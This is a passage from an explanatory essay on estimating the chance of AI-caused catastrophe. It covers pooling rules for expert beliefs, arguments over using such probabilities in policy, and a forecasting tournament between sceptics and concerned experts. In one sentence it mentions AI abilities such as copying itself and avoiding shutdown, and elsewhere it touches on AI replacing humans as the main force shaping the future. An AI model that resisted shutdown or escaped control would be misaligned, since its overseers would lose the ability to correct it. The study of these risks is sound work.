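Dempster's and Yager's rules both multiply each part of one expert's triplet by each part of the other's. In the second row, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and agree on safety with a weight of 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying one expert's weight on catastrophe by the other's weight on safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling,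 which is closer to an average.

The experts' original numbers are the same in every row, yet belief varies from 3% to 32%. Lohn admits that the number of rules and the strange results they sometimes give are an important shortcoming, and that no rule is always best. He also warns that people have had less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probability, so their answers may be less accurate. His main aim is clearer communication, and the triplets serve it best before anyone combines them, when readers can see whether two experts disagree about the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, or how much is unknown.

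### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimated probabilities of human extinction from AI. They accept that such forecasts can be useful for academic work and private decisions. But a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so to people who disagree, and they see no adequate justification for the numbers.

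Forecasters can't derive a probability of human extinction caused by AI from similar past events, as car insurers do for their risks, because nothing sufficiently similar has happened. They also lack a reliable theory to derive it from. Scientists have one for asteroids because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

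Even a good track record is little evidence that a forecaster estimates very small probabilities accurately. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

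The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. In the same tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The two groups' short-term records therefore give no reason to prefer either figure.

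Their argument that scoring rules inflate risk estimates is weaker. It is based partly on the fact that the rules reward a forecaster with a wide range of possible probabilities for reporting the mean, when the forecaster's "true belief" might be closer to the median. But by the law of total probability, the mean is the right probability for a single event, so the rules reward the correct answer here.

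Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting AI milestones, which happen often enough to show who forecasts them well. For example, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that opened in April 2026 asked for the longest 80% time horizon that an AI would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One measurement is weak evidence about who forecasts best, but it tested these forecasts within weeks.

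Hickman replies that forecasts can be useful even without similar past events, because changes in them summarise new evidence. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing contradictory predictions.

Hickman also describes someone who puts AI risk at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a cyberattack that has a 1% chance of happening. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. The example supports Hickman's case for using numbers, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had just said "very unlikely" each time.

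One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a view about how governments should act under uncertainty, and people can reject it even if they accept all of the essay's claims about forecasts.

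It is more practical to work out the decision thresholds first. A researcher on the MTAIR project recommends this in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, because a probability of doom matters only in relation to particular decisions. If a measure is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, policymakers don't need to settle whether the risk is 1% or 20%. They do need to settle it if the measure is worthwhile only above 8%, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections then apply in full.

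### Why careful forecasters still disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why some estimates of AI risk are low and others high. In spring 2023, it recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debating, the sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the debate.

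The gap doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It also doesn't seem to come from different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

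The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the sceptics and the concerned group start from different views of how the world works. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also had more trust than the sceptics in theoretical arguments with many steps.

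Evidence available soon may not bring them much closer. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

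Averaging the two final medians gives about 10%, a figure that describes neither group. Forecasters would tell readers more by giving both medians and the reason for the gap. They should also explain how the gap depends on the question. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The question changed both the period and the outcome, so it isn't clear which change narrowed the gap more.

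The institute's 2026 surveys, of a different and larger group, also suggest that superforecasters' doubts don't depend on slow progress. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. When forecasters explained their estimates of a much larger catastrophe, some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about whether that would happen.

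### What a report should state

A useful report can be short. Five points would cover most of what a reader needs to know about Bates's simulation, and a forecast of a date needs a sixth.

- The event, the period and the assumptions: a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, with no deadline, given that AGI exists.
- The average used and the shape of the results: an arithmetic mean of 9.65%, with about half of the results below 3%.
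- The links between inputs: the mean is 9.65% if each step comes from a randomly chosen person and 17.3% if each person's answers stay together.
- The structures tried: 9.8% for a chain of steps and 6.7% for a race between outcomes.
- The inputs that matter most: whether people avoid giving AGI a catastrophic task, and whether a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity.
- For a date: the median, a range with its percentiles, and the chance that the milestone never arrives.
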